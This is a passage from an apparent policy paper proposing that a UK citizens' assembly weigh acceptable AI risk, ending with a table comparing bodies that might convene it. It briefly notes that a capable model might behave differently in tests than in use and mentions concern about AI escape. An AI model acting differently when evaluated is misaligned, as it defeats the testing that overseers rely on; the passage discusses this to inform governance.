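Each row requires ten times as much testing as the one above and delays a product that might help hospitals or small firms. No number of runs brings the last column to zero. The figures also hold only if the model behaves in tests as it does in use, which a capable system might not. Specialists can explain all this, but they have no special authority to decide which row is good enough, or whether a model that anyone can download and nobody can recall should face a stricter limit than one its developer can switch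 off. Those are judgements about acceptable risk, similar to ones ordinary people make about medicines and nuclear power. Opinion polls would be a poor substitute for deliberation because they give only broad indicators of what the public thinks, as Frazier (2026) says in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*.

The assembly could hear evidence from the kinds of witness who came to the October hearing, and from critics who think that talk of escape distracts from present harms. AISI could check factual claims from every side, as nuclear experts did in Korea, and say publicly when a developer had refused it access. The Commons might again share the cost with charities, preferably ones with no financial stake in AI and no settled view on it.

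The committee could itself respond to the assembly. It would publish the advice, say which conditions it accepted, turn those into recommendations and question ministers about them. The government would have two months to reply. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, and its members could propose the assembly's conditions as amendments. If the assembly met over several weekends in spring, ministers would have its advice some months before the Manchester summit. They could still ignore it, so the committee should ask the AI Cabinet Committee, before the assembly's first session, to promise publicly to answer each recommendation.

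### The candidates compared

| Candidate | Remit to ask | Power to act | Confidential evidence | Money | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and its ministry | Yes | The ministry can set policy and propose laws; AISI cannot regulate | Good while developers co-operate | Ample | Part of government; AISI has research ties to one developer |
| Emergency-planning and public health agencies | Preparing for disasters and responding to them | Over their own plans only | Threat assessments, but little from inside laboratories | Enough for a jury | Few ties to laboratories; answer to ministers |
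| Parliamentary committee | Yes, if the subject falls to that committee | Can recommend, question and propose amendments | Can call for documents, with little hold over foreign firms | Limited; may need charities | Good; members from several parties |
| European Commission and AI Office | Yes | Strong within the EU market | Can demand it by law but seldom share it | Ample | Has its own AI policy to defend; heavy lobbying |
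| United Nations | Broad, outside the military field | Only through member states | None by right | Scarce | Free of laboratories, dependent on governments |
| AI laboratories | Anything they choose | Immediate, over their own models | Complete, for their own models | Ample | None from themselves |
| Foundations and charities | Whatever their charters allow | None | Only what others share | Varies | Good, if donors have no stake |
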